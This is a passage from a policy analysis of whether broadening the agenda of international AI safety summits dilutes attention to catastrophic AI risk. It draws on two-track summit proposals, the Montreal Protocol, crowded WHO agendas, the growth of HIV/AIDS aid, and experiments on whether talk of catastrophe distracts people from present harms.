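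### Learning about a danger at a meeting on something else

A minister who comes to discuss farming software may hear for the first time how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the people Transformer spoke to before the New Delhi summit hoped it would "socialize norms" and get delegates used to talking about the risks of the most advanced AI. Adams and several partner organisations planned to use the summit to launch an AI safety research network for countries that have had little say on the subject.

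A participant from Nepal in the UN's AI dialogue wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* that many people in the Global South effectively equate AI with ChatGPT. Someone who knows AI only as a chatbot has little reason to think about a system that escapes its operators' control.

But delegations at a broad summit may skip the session on severe risks. Suppose a narrow meeting of 28 delegations spends all its time on these risks, while a broad one has 100 delegations and parallel sessions. If a quarter of the delegations at the broad meeting attend the session on severe risks, 25 hear about them, fewer than at the narrow meeting. The broad meeting might still do more good if most of the 25 were new to the subject, or if the host put it in a plenary session, which is harder to skip.

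Familiarity could also weaken the focus on catastrophic risk by leading participants to ask for more topics. The Nepalese participant left the UN dialogue wanting more discussion of the environment, Indigenous communities, sexual and gender minorities, and people with disabilities. Those requests are reasonable, but if every new participant makes some, less and less time will be left for catastrophic risk.

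### A forum that is there when a crisis comes

One international governance expert asked Transformer to "imagine if the series just ended". He thought that if something terrible happened in 2029 and everyone agreed that governments had to meet, they would be very grateful to have a summit series already running. When the podcast host suggested to Cuéllar that summits produce photographs and unenforced declarations, Cuéllar said he would rather live in a world with the summits than without them. He recalled that eradicating smallpox and cutting nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to about 12,000 also took many meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

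This argument depends on a broad agenda making a series of meetings more likely to continue. If a narrow series had an 80 per cent chance each year of finding a willing host and enough guests, and a broad one had a 95 per cent chance, their chances of lasting six years would be 26 per cent (0.8⁶) and 74 per cent (0.95⁶). Nobody knows the true figures, but a host that can offer its voters investment and jobs probably finds it easier to justify the expense.

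A summit series that survives by keeping a broad agenda also has to be useful in an emergency. By then its staff and guests might be better suited to a trade fair, with few people who know how to handle a dangerous model. Governments can also organise a meeting quickly if they want to. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it in November, about five months later. An existing series is therefore most valuable in a crisis that cannot wait that long. It also helps with slower work, because somebody can check old promises at the next meeting. Partnership on AI has said it will track the commitments from all the summits so far.

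### Support that costs something

Each of these arguments works only if states that joined for jobs or computing power later accept burdens to reduce the catastrophic risk. In AI, these states could open institutes to test models or restrict dangerous biological software. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by contributors from eight countries of the Global South, recommends regional AI safety institutes, so there is some demand for such measures.

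CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* is another partial sign. It describes a coalition that asked the UN to define forbidden uses of AI and to discuss moratoria on systems with unacceptable risks. The coalition appears to consist of campaign groups, though, and its main concern is human rights rather than catastrophe. Governments interested in AI investment might take a different view.

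The New Delhi summit also produced two voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, according to South Centre. The companies would help governments understand how people use AI, much as Abhishek Singh had hoped, and improve tests of how well their systems work in different languages and cultures. Neither commitment deals directly with misuse or loss of control.

Climate negotiations suggest how a broad agenda could help states agree on the added subjects but do less for the original one. Jepsen (2011), in *Fra konflikt til kompromis*, a Danish study of the talks, found that linking issues had helped states agree on technology, deforestation, adaptation and finance, but had helped less with agreement on cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

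## The case for separate tracks, and where the three positions part

Some people accept both the complaint about lost focus and the argument for wide participation, and conclude that one meeting cannot serve both purposes. They favour a *two-track design*, in which a small group handles the catastrophic risk while a wider group discusses the other subjects. Governments did something similar in health when they set up the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership on epidemic threats, outside WHO. Velasco and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal for AI shortly before the Paris summit and posted it as a preprint in January 2026. The 30 co-authors include Nicolas Miailhe, who complained of dilution before New Delhi, and Sumaya Nur Adan, who had argued for including the Global South, though they may not all agree with every recommendation.

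### Who would sit in each track

Velasco and colleagues thought the summits had found a useful niche, because the G7, the G20 and the UN all discuss AI but none of them concentrates on the most capable systems. They compared three possible scopes:

- The narrowest covers only the safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley. It allows steady work on the risks, but governments may see it as too negative.
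- A middle option adds the benefits of the same systems, such as faster scientific discovery and fair access. The Seoul summit of 2024 came close to this.
- The widest takes in AI subjects that have little to do with advanced systems, such as ordinary misinformation. France chose this one. Velasco and colleagues feared that it would draw the talks into other disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

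Their two-track design keeps the first scope for Track 1 and moves the opportunities to Track 2. Membership of Track 1 would depend on criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggested 15 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The leading AI companies would also attend, possibly as observers. The list omits 13 of the 29 signatories of the Bletchley declaration, including Brazil and all three African signatories (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The omitted countries could still take part in Track 2, to which the host would invite a wider set of countries.

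A committee of Track 1 members would set the Track 1 agenda and keep a multi-year plan, while each host would set the agenda for Track 2. The previous, present and next hosts would work together as a "troika" so that the plan doesn't lapse when the host changes. Velasco and colleagues took the idea of a shared agenda from the European Union, where three successive presidencies plan 18 months together. The core group would also meet between the yearly summits to check progress, and any political declaration would focus on Track 1.

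An informal troika is already possible because India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are hosting in succession. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes close collaboration with India on the preparations, and Swissinfo reports that the Swiss president looked forward to working with the Emirates. But nobody has created the core group. The strategic direction the Council announced in August 2026, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", does not mention a separate track for advanced AI. Under the proposed rules, only Track 1 members could bid to host, and Switzerland is not on the suggested list.

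The people the Swiss organisers have heard from seem to have little interest in such a track. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 written submissions. The contributors wanted a few practical results instead of another declaration, and more participation from the Global South. The six areas suggested for the summit include AI literacy, human rights and computing power for regulated industries, but none is specifically about the most capable models. Some participants wanted less "risk rhetoric". This was not a representative survey, and many of the questions were about Switzerland's own strengths.

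### The ozone treaty

Velasco and colleagues argue for a clear scope by citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying gases. They credit part of its success to its clearly defined subject. The original treaty did have a short agenda, listing particular chemicals and setting dates for cutting their production and use.

That was not enough to bring in China and India, the largest developing countries. They expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for the switch to newer chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed that richer countries would pay into a fund to cover the extra cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them another reason to join. Every UN member has now ratified the treaty.

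In 2023 the parties agreed to refill the fund with just under 1 billion dollars, the largest amount so far, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. Developing countries also help run the fund, with seven seats on its executive committee, the same number as the other parties, under the parties' *Decision XXXVII/19* (UNEP, 2025). The developing-country members currently include Brazil, Cameroon and Lesotho. The parties renegotiate the fund's size every three years, and in July 2026 they discussed a first estimate of what it will need for 2027–2029, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*.

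The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence for limiting an agreement's subjects, but not for limiting its members. Its fund adds little to the agenda because it pays developing countries for the hard part of the treaty's own task, replacing the chemicals. A similar fund for AI, which Velasco and colleagues do not propose, might pay for laboratories that test models or for controls on software that could help design a pathogen.

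The treaty's scope also grew in 2016, when the parties extended it to a group of gases that warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer. A significant part of the 2023 money is for dealing with these gases. The addition was closely related to the treaty's original subject, because industry had adopted the gases as substitutes for the banned ones. The comparison with AI is also limited because manufacturers could sell a substitute for the banned chemicals, while a company told not to release its most advanced model may have nothing as good to sell.

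### Objections to a small core group

The first objection is that a core group excludes most of the world. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats this as unfair, since a few countries already hold most of the power over AI rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) puts more weight on the practical concern that rules may have to be global to work, because criminals and terrorists can move to a country that hasn't adopted them or hide their location.

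Excluded countries can also join a rival group, as Adan had warned. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new Chinese-led body, compared 15 AI organisations, agreements and declarations. The Western ones, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, concentrated on safety and rights and had narrow or middling membership. Almost none of the 15 combined a focus on development with membership open to all countries, as the Chinese-led body aims to do. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), that body began work in July 2026 with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. China had its own reasons to set it up, so a more inclusive summit series might not have prevented it.

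Velasco and colleagues reply that a small group reaches agreement more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in other global bodies that deal with AI in general. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). A small group may also be enough to regulate the training of the most advanced models, since Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that such rules need to cover only the 5 to 10 biggest companies. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it in any country. The UN dialogue also gives governments outside the small group no vote on what the group decides.

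Another objection is that the core group would have no reason to share the benefits. In the earlier example, poor states accepted the cost of monitoring for diseases because the same package gave them vaccines. With separate tracks, the core group could settle the safety rules without the other countries, which would then have nothing to offer in return for the computing power they want. Velasco and colleagues do want Track 2 to discuss fair access, but they leave the core group free to ignore the result.

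Belfield, also one of their co-authors, suggested connecting the two through an international AI agency with a dual mandate: to promote research and shared benefits, and to check that members follow safety rules. A second agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they complied. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes peaceful uses of nuclear power and inspects facilities. The plan would give other countries a reason to accept the rules, but it would also bring back issue linkage. It also depends on chip-exporting governments being willing to sell. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led body, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

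The third objection is that a great power could ignore a small track as easily as a large one. The proposal needs the United States and China more than any other members, and in September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. To discourage withdrawal, *Advancing a Global Framework* proposes regularly assessing each country's participation and linking the results to its reputation. That might influence a middle-sized country that wants to host a summit, but it would probably have little effect on a superpower.

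Supporters of small groups can point to what the two governments did in private that same month. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, offered Chinese officials an AI incident alert system and left export controls on chips out of the proposal. The two countries then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China agreed to the talks without first getting looser chip controls, which were among President Xi's main requests that week.

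That is only an agreement to talk, and it came from a summit between Trump and Xi where AI was "just one item on a crowded agenda", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. The agreement also involved two governments rather than sixteen. If the United States and China prefer to talk alone, the other members of Track 1 may have little to do.

### When each position would be right

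A simple calculation shows how each of the three positions can be right under different conditions. Let the value of an agenda be the chance that states reach agreement, multiplied by how strongly the agreement protects against the catastrophic risk, from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection). The numbers below are illustrative.

| Agenda | Chance of agreement | Strength | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
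| Narrow | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Broad, with fairly firm provisions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Broad, with weaker provisions | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Separate track, with the great powers | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Separate track, one great power absent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The broad agenda triples the chance of agreement, so it is better than the narrow one if it keeps more than a third of the narrow one's strength. Two diplomats could agree that a summit text had become much weaker and still disagree about whether the broad agenda was a mistake, if one put the remaining strength slightly above a third and the other slightly below.

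The break-even point depends on how willing governments are to act on the danger alone. If a frightening incident raised the chance of a narrow agreement from 0.2 to 0.4, a broad agreement would need to keep two thirds of the narrow one's strength to be worth as much. The case for a narrow agenda is therefore strongest just after such an incident. In quieter years a narrow meeting may produce nothing, and some governments may attend only because of the added subjects.

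The strength assigned to a separate track has to reflect how much of the danger its members control. In the table, the core group's rules are as firm as those of the narrow agenda, but they cover only 70 per cent of the danger when both great powers take part and 30 per cent when one stays away. The core group is the best option in the table in the first case and the worst in the second. A small group would cover less of the danger from pandemics, because an outbreak can start in a country outside it.

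Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a provision half as strong gives half the protection, which may be wrong. A duty to report AI incidents could miss the most dangerous incidents if it exempted military projects. A disease surveillance network could still give a useful warning if it covered most countries but not all. The calculation also leaves out the value of the other subjects on the broad agenda. A government that needs vaccines or computing power could reasonably prefer that agenda even if the provision's strength were 0.3.

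### Three disagreements about facts

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much a fair say for poorer countries is worth if it makes agreement slower. But much of it depends on three questions of fact.

One disagreement is over whether attention is fixed, as the crowding-out argument assumes. If it is, a broad agreement will tend to weaken as its agenda grows. If new subjects bring their own officials, money and meeting time, the loss could be small. Separate tracks would help most in the intermediate case, where specialists have time to spare but ministers do not. They would help much less if the same few people had to attend both tracks.

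People also disagree about whether linked deals produce real commitments on the difficult subject. Critics of broad agendas expect states to take the gains and leave the burdensome duties vague or postpone them, so agreement would be likely but those duties would have almost no force. Evidence that package deals usually pass would not settle this, because the difficult provisions may have been stripped of substance during negotiation. If those provisions do survive, separating the tracks would give up a useful bargain.

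The third question is whether breadth causes the neglect. If the cause is forgetful voters, a change of government or distrust between rival powers, the long agenda is mostly a symptom, and neither a shorter one nor a separate track would restore the lost commitments. Trump's position in September 2026 is some evidence for this view. He rejected global controls on AI and wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department, and a shorter summit agenda seems unlikely to have changed his mind.

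## Does adding subjects reduce the attention each one gets?

The claim that long agendas crowd out catastrophic risks assumes that attention is roughly fixed. Researchers and officials have tested this assumption against meeting agendas, UN documents, aid budgets and people's worries, and the results depend on which of these they measured.

### Longer agendas at WHO

The World Health Assembly of May 2014 had a record number of agenda items, documents and resolutions, according to *News* (2014), a round-up in the *Journal of Global Health*. Devex's *5 WHO reforms at the 69th World Health Assembly* reported that Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, called the 2016 Assembly "record-breaking". *No Shorter Floor Statements Nor Cap On Agenda Items, Says WHO Board* (Saez, 2017) cited WHO papers showing that the number of items had grown by 50 per cent in the seven years to early 2017. If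 the Assembly's working hours had stayed the same, the average time for each item would have fallen by a third.

Members can work longer hours to cover more subjects, though. The Executive Board had its heaviest agenda ever at its January 2017 session, yet members finished a day early after three evening sessions. Chan praised them for this but said the longer agenda had increased expenses and her staff's workload.

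The 2014 World Health Assembly met while Ebola was spreading in West Africa. Its main resolutions covered subjects such as mercury, violence against women, newborn health and the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks. WHO did not declare Ebola an international emergency until August. Critics of the slow response have mostly blamed budget cuts and WHO's reluctance to confront the governments concerned, rather than the crowded agenda.

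Counting items is also a rough way to measure breadth. WHO's *Forward-looking planning schedule of expected agenda items* (2020) lists the items that WHO's rules and earlier decisions already required the Board to discuss in later years. It lists 36 for January 2021, before any state had proposed a new one. Fourteen were on health subjects, such as patient safety and polio, and another fourteen were on WHO's own budget, governance, committees and staff. The rest were mostly opening and closing business and routine reports. One item, on non-communicable diseases, covered mental health, nutrition, physical activity and cancer.

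The schedule had only 28 items for January 2024, but states had more time to add items to later sessions, so this does not mean that WHO expected shorter agendas. The Board's session of May and June 2023 was due to have 15 items and ended up with 17, according to WHO's *Report of the Executive Board on its 153rd and 154th sessions* (2024).

Health emergencies had a prominent place on the schedule. "WHO's work in health emergencies" was scheduled for every January from 2021 to 2025, and in January 2024 three of the four health items were about emergencies or polio. Carrying old items forward makes the agenda long, but it also keeps health emergencies on it.

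A subject can come up every year without getting a useful discussion. WHO's *Propositions en vue d'améliorer l'efficacité des organes directeurs de l'OMS* (December 2023), a report by the Director-General on making the Board and the Assembly more effective, described their agendas as too long and made up almost entirely of standing items and earlier mandates, which left little time for strategic debate about the future. This is a particular problem for catastrophic risks, because most of the useful work on them has to be done before anything happens.

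The paper also describes how the Assembly's past decisions add to its agenda. The Assembly adopts about 18 resolutions and 25 decisions a year, and many of them require progress reports of about 600 words, which delegates hurry through near the end of the meeting. If ten of these texts each year required three later reports each, the Assembly would soon have 30 reports a year to consider, even if nobody proposed another subject.

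Small delegations suffer most. In the weeks before a Board session, informal talks on draft texts often run back to back from early morning until late evening, and small delegations cannot always take part. In 2019, Bulgaria sent 5 people, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 15, Sweden 28 and the United States 50, according to Irwin (2020) in *Reforming the World Health Assembly*. Larger delegations can cover more meetings, which gives them an advantage even though each country has one vote.

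Poorer countries have complained about this. Tanzania, speaking for WHO's African region at a Board meeting in June 2017, complained that the growing number of items had put the region at a disadvantage, according to WHO's *Provisional summary records of the second meeting* (2017). Brazil made the same point about smaller delegations. This is a problem for the argument that a broad agenda brings more countries in, because some of the states it is supposed to attract may be the least able to follow the discussions.

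### Attempts to shorten the agenda

Most governments say they want a shorter agenda, but they disagree about how to get one. In January 2017 the Board considered capping the number of items and cutting speaking time from three minutes to two, but adopted neither. Sweden could accept a "soft upper limit" on items but not the shorter speeches. Thailand was worried about any limit on items, and the African region refused to support measures that would infringe members' rights.

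The Board turned instead to a 200-point scoring system for ranking proposals to add items. It could help a neglected danger if it gave enough weight to severity, but the discussion in June showed how hard this would be. New Zealand had tried the system on several projects and found that large, general programmes with a high impact would score badly. Brazil wanted one of the criteria to mention a health "emergency" instead of a "threat", which would presumably have favoured outbreaks that had already begun. Italy, by contrast, wanted proposals to earn points for addressing issues that were likely to become priorities. The system also covered only new proposals, so it did not affect items already on the agenda.

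In the December 2023 paper the Director-General tried again, suggesting that the Board's chair, in consultation with WHO staff, could limit the number of items at each session. A new committee would examine technical subjects in detail, so that the Board could discuss its conclusions instead of repeating the discussion of every item. Jaume Vidal of Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, called this "the right diagnosis but the wrong remedy" in comments published in Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO mulls proposal to reform procedures*. Vidal thought that such a major change should not come from small groups of member states. In 2024 the Board adopted a discretionary mandate to postpone items, and in May 2025 it received a report on how the mandate was working, according to WHO's list of documents (2025). Postponement can protect an urgent subject or delay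 it, depending on who decides, and usually few people argue for attention to rare dangers.

In February 2026 the Board agreed on further measures, including firmer deadlines for draft resolutions, but did not settle a proposal to require support from three states in at least two regions for each new text. Fletcher (2026), in *WHO Executive Board Adopts New Efficiency Measures But Can They Stick?*, reported that a handful of very political items, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and reproductive health, were taking up a growing share of the discussion. Norway's representative spent several hours negotiating a compromise so that WHO could keep working with five reproductive health organisations. The Board also agreed to discuss two overlapping reports on health in the Palestinian territories together, after the duplication had taken up hours of the Assembly's time since 2024.

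A single dispute can take more time than ten routine items, and a forum could shorten its agenda without giving catastrophic risks any more time. At the Assembly in May 2026, Russia complained that there were too many political items and proposed merging the item on health emergencies with the one on the health effects of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the daily briefing of People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health campaigners. The merger would have shortened the agenda by one item, but pandemics and other emergencies would have had to share a session with the war.

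The reforms may be having some early effect. The 2026 Assembly adopted 13 resolutions and more than 20 decisions, according to *79th World Health Assembly concludes in Geneva* (2026) by News On AIR, India's public broadcaster. That is fewer resolutions than the usual 18 or so, but it is only one year.

### Attention that moves in jumps

The disputes over Ukraine and Gaza fit a pattern that political scientists first described in national politics. Jones and Baumgartner reported that the US government's agenda mostly changes little from year to year but occasionally changes a great deal. Magnus Lundgren, Theresa Squatrito and Jonas Tallberg (2018), in *Stability and change in international policy-making*, found the same for international bodies.

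Researchers look for this pattern by calculating the yearly change in each subject's share of the agenda and plotting all the changes in one chart. If a forum adjusted smoothly to events, the chart would look roughly like a bell curve, with many moderate changes. If attention moves in jumps, the chart has a tall spike around zero, because most shares hardly move, and more very large changes than a bell curve would have.

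Crowding out may come from a sudden jump in one subject's share of attention rather than from the gradual lengthening of the list. If a forum gives twenty subjects 5 per cent of its time each, adding a twenty-first with an equal share reduces each to only about 4.8 per cent. If one of the original twenty instead jumps to 25 per cent, the other nineteen fall to about 3.9 per cent on average, losing about a fifth of their time.

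A catastrophic risk may be the subject that suddenly gains attention. A pandemic takes over a health meeting almost at once, and cancer or tuberculosis loses time. Before the outbreak, though, the same risk is one of the nineteen subjects. A forum whose attention shifts like this will probably go through the same cycle of panic and neglect as national governments, however long its agenda is. Lundgren and colleagues studied how agendas change over time, not whether adding a subject takes attention from another, so their work does not settle the dispute.

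### Reserved time for health emergencies

WHO's member states have set aside time for emergencies, which addresses the problem more directly than shortening the agenda. After WHO's Director-General described COVID-19 as a pandemic in March 2020, the Executive Board took months to meet, even online. Critics blamed the delay for poor communication between WHO and its members, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Board Greenlights New Emergencies Committee*. In 2022 the Board approved a Standing Committee on Health Emergency Prevention, Preparedness and Response, which reports to the Board.

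The committee met four times between December 2022 and April 2024, for a total of seven days, according to WHO's page *Standing Committee on Health Emergency Prevention, Preparedness and Response*. The last meeting ran for six hours a day. If the others did the same, delegates had about 42 hours reserved for emergencies.

WHO's *Standard operating procedures for extraordinary meetings of the Standing Committee* (2024) require the committee to hold an extra meeting, ideally within 24 hours, once the Director-General determines that there is an international health emergency. The emergency therefore doesn't have to compete with other subjects for a place on an agenda. But the rule applies only after an emergency has begun, so prevention has to be handled in the ordinary meetings.

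Reserving time for a subject also has drawbacks. The December 2023 paper criticized the overlap between the Standing Committee, the budget committee, the Board and the Assembly, and called for a clearer division of work. A subject that goes through all these bodies gets more hours, but delegates may repeat themselves during some of them. The Standing Committee's report also adds an item to the Board's agenda. A country with two or three health diplomats in Geneva has to take one of them off other work to attend the extra meetings.

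The committee was not guaranteed to last either. Its original mandate ran until the Assembly of May 2025, and members disagreed over an extension that February, as Ramakrishnan (2025), in *WHO*, reported for the Third World Network, a research and campaign group based in Malaysia. The committee seems to have survived, since the provisional agenda for February 2026, as reproduced by People's Health Movement (2026), still had an item for its report.

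The committee's history suggests that a forum with a very long agenda can still reserve time for one subject, provided members agree to do so while they remember why it mattered. The committee's members agreed two years into the COVID-19 pandemic. Advocates for a danger that has never happened, such as loss of control over an AI system, would have to ask for reserved time without a recent disaster to remind members of the risk.

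### Counting mentions in UN documents

In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson counted mentions of existential risk, meaning a danger to the survival of humanity, in the UN Digital Library, an online archive of United Nations documents. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69 per cent) were about nuclear war, leaving 30 for all other dangers combined.

In UN documents, this kind of language usually seems to refer to nuclear weapons. The UN has dealt with the subject since the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, which set up a commission on atomic energy and called for the elimination of atomic weapons. Diplomats have since built up treaties, committees and a vocabulary around it.

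But the count is a poor measure of how much work the UN does on each danger. A WHO report on pandemic influenza can run to many pages without calling the disease an existential risk, and a speaker can use the phrase in a speech that leads to nothing. A single total also can't show whether nuclear war took attention from other dangers, because it doesn't show change over time. If diplomats had never discussed nuclear weapons, there is no reason to think they would have written 67 more passages about asteroids or engineered viruses. They might just as well have lost interest in existential risks altogether.

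Even with a count for every year, a researcher would have to choose between measuring shares and totals. For example, a forum might produce 1,000 documents a year, 10 of them about pandemics, and then 3,000 a year, 15 of them about pandemics, after its agenda widens. The share about pandemics would have halved, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the number would have risen by half. Whether pandemics have lost attention depends on whether ministers read a fixed number of documents or have staff who read everything on their own subject.

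### When aid for HIV/AIDS grew

Money is easier to compare than mentions, and health aid has a good example of a subject that grew fast. Around 2000, donors began to spend much more on HIV/AIDS in poorer countries. People who worked on other health problems complained that this was taking their funds. Others thought the AIDS campaign had persuaded donors to care about health in general, so every programme would gain.

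In *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008), the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman compared aid from 1992 to 2005 for HIV/AIDS, population programmes (mostly family planning), health systems and the control of infectious diseases. The share of aid going to HIV/AIDS grew rapidly while population aid stagnated. Total aid for health and population quadrupled over the same years, which left room for some other programmes to grow. Shiffman concluded that displacement was probably happening, but that the overall growth had softened it.

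Shiffman, David Berlan and Tamara Hafner tracked health aid to 2007 in *Has aid for AIDS raised all health funding boats?* (2009). HIV/AIDS had grown from about 5 per cent of health aid in 1998 to nearly half. Aid for other infectious diseases had also increased, perhaps with help from the AIDS campaign. Aid for health systems and reproductive health had hardly grown, so the rise in AIDS funding had not brought increases in every area of health.

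A subject's share of funding can fall while its budget rises. If total aid grew from 4 billion dollars to 16 billion while the share for HIV/AIDS rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the share for everything else would fall from 95 to 50 per cent, but its funding would grow from 3.8 billion to 8 billion. Someone who ran a malaria programme might be pleased with that growth, or might think that funding for everything else would have reached 12 billion without HIV/AIDS.

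Totals alone can't settle who is right, because they don't show what donors would have done otherwise. Grace Lordan, Kam Ki Tang and Fabrizio Carmignani (2011) compared countries that received aid, allowing for differences between countries and years. They tested whether more aid for HIV/AIDS went with less for other purposes. It did for malaria, where the effect was large, and for general support to health systems, but not for tuberculosis. The malaria result is compatible with the growth in aid for infectious diseases, because aid for malaria could rise and still be lower than it would have been otherwise.

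More health funding does not always increase care, because health workers have to provide it. Karen Grépin (2012) studied health services in sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010 and found that aid for HIV had reduced childhood immunisation in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers. Some maternal services, such as blood tests during pregnancy, seemed to benefit. Clinics that test pregnant women for HIV can use the same visit and much of the same equipment for other tests, while vaccinating children is separate work for the same nurses.

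The effect of adding a subject seems to depend on which resource is short and how closely the new work is related to the old. A new subject could bring its own funding and still weaken a forum's work on pandemics if both relied on the same few specialists. If the new subject was laboratory capacity for ordinary diseases, pandemic work might benefit, because the same laboratories can identify a new virus.

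The comparison is limited because HIV/AIDS was killing millions of people a year and had a well-organised movement behind it, which put it in a much better position to gain money than a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A rare danger would more often be in the position of family planning or malaria. The years around 2005 were also unusually good for health aid. In 2025 the United States and several other donors cut theirs sharply, and when the total is shrinking, growth can't make up for a subject's smaller share.

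### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many people who discuss AI make the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay replying to the editorial, describes a similar article in the *Washington Post*. The critics' examples of present harm include biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

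Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the complaint out as a formal argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

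Swoboda and colleagues then asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to 25.2 billion dollars, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. Many academics and politicians signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the group is not disinterested. Their three questions are still useful, and anyone who thinks that jobs and culture crowded out safety at the Paris summit has to answer them too.

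People who thought Bletchley was too narrow and people who thought New Delhi was too broad both assume that attention is limited, so more attention to one kind of risk means less for the other.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the assumption on members of the public in three online experiments in 2024, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Apart from a control group, which read no headlines, each person read five news headlines with short introductions. These were all about AI as a catastrophic risk, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the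 style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes. In the first study, they rated only how far AI would cause or be capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so they asked about likelihood and seriousness separately in the second study. In the third, they asked all three questions.

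As expected, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the effect in the third study was 0.31 points and statistically weaker.

If worry were a fixed quantity, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen in the same group. The changes were as follows.

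| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
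| How serious would they be? | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious would they be? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck alone, which is why the adjusted p-values matter.

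Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought the immediate harms would be, which narrowly misses significance. That result supports the distraction complaint, but the larger third study used the same scale and found a small increase. Its measure was probably steadier, because participants rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas those in the second study rated only one.

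People also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe throughout, even after reading about catastrophe. Such headlines evidently do not make people forget present harms.

Participants in the experiments were paid survey-takers recruited through Prolific, and they answered soon after reading five headlines. Months of news coverage might affect them differently. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms, while critics of broad summits fear the reverse. Concern about catastrophe may be easier to displace because people rated catastrophe as less likely to begin with.

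### Worry and attention

The psychological theory of a "finite pool of worry", which long predates the dispute over AI, holds that people have only so much capacity for concern, so a new worry pushes out an old one. In a well-known example, James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Elke Weber reported in 2004 that when farmers in Argentina became more worried about the climate, they became less worried about politics, although the political risks had not changed.

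COVID-19 was a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, early in the pandemic. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and people still saw it as a bigger threat than COVID-19. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) used surveys and Twitter posts to measure worry and attention separately. When people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry less about climate change.

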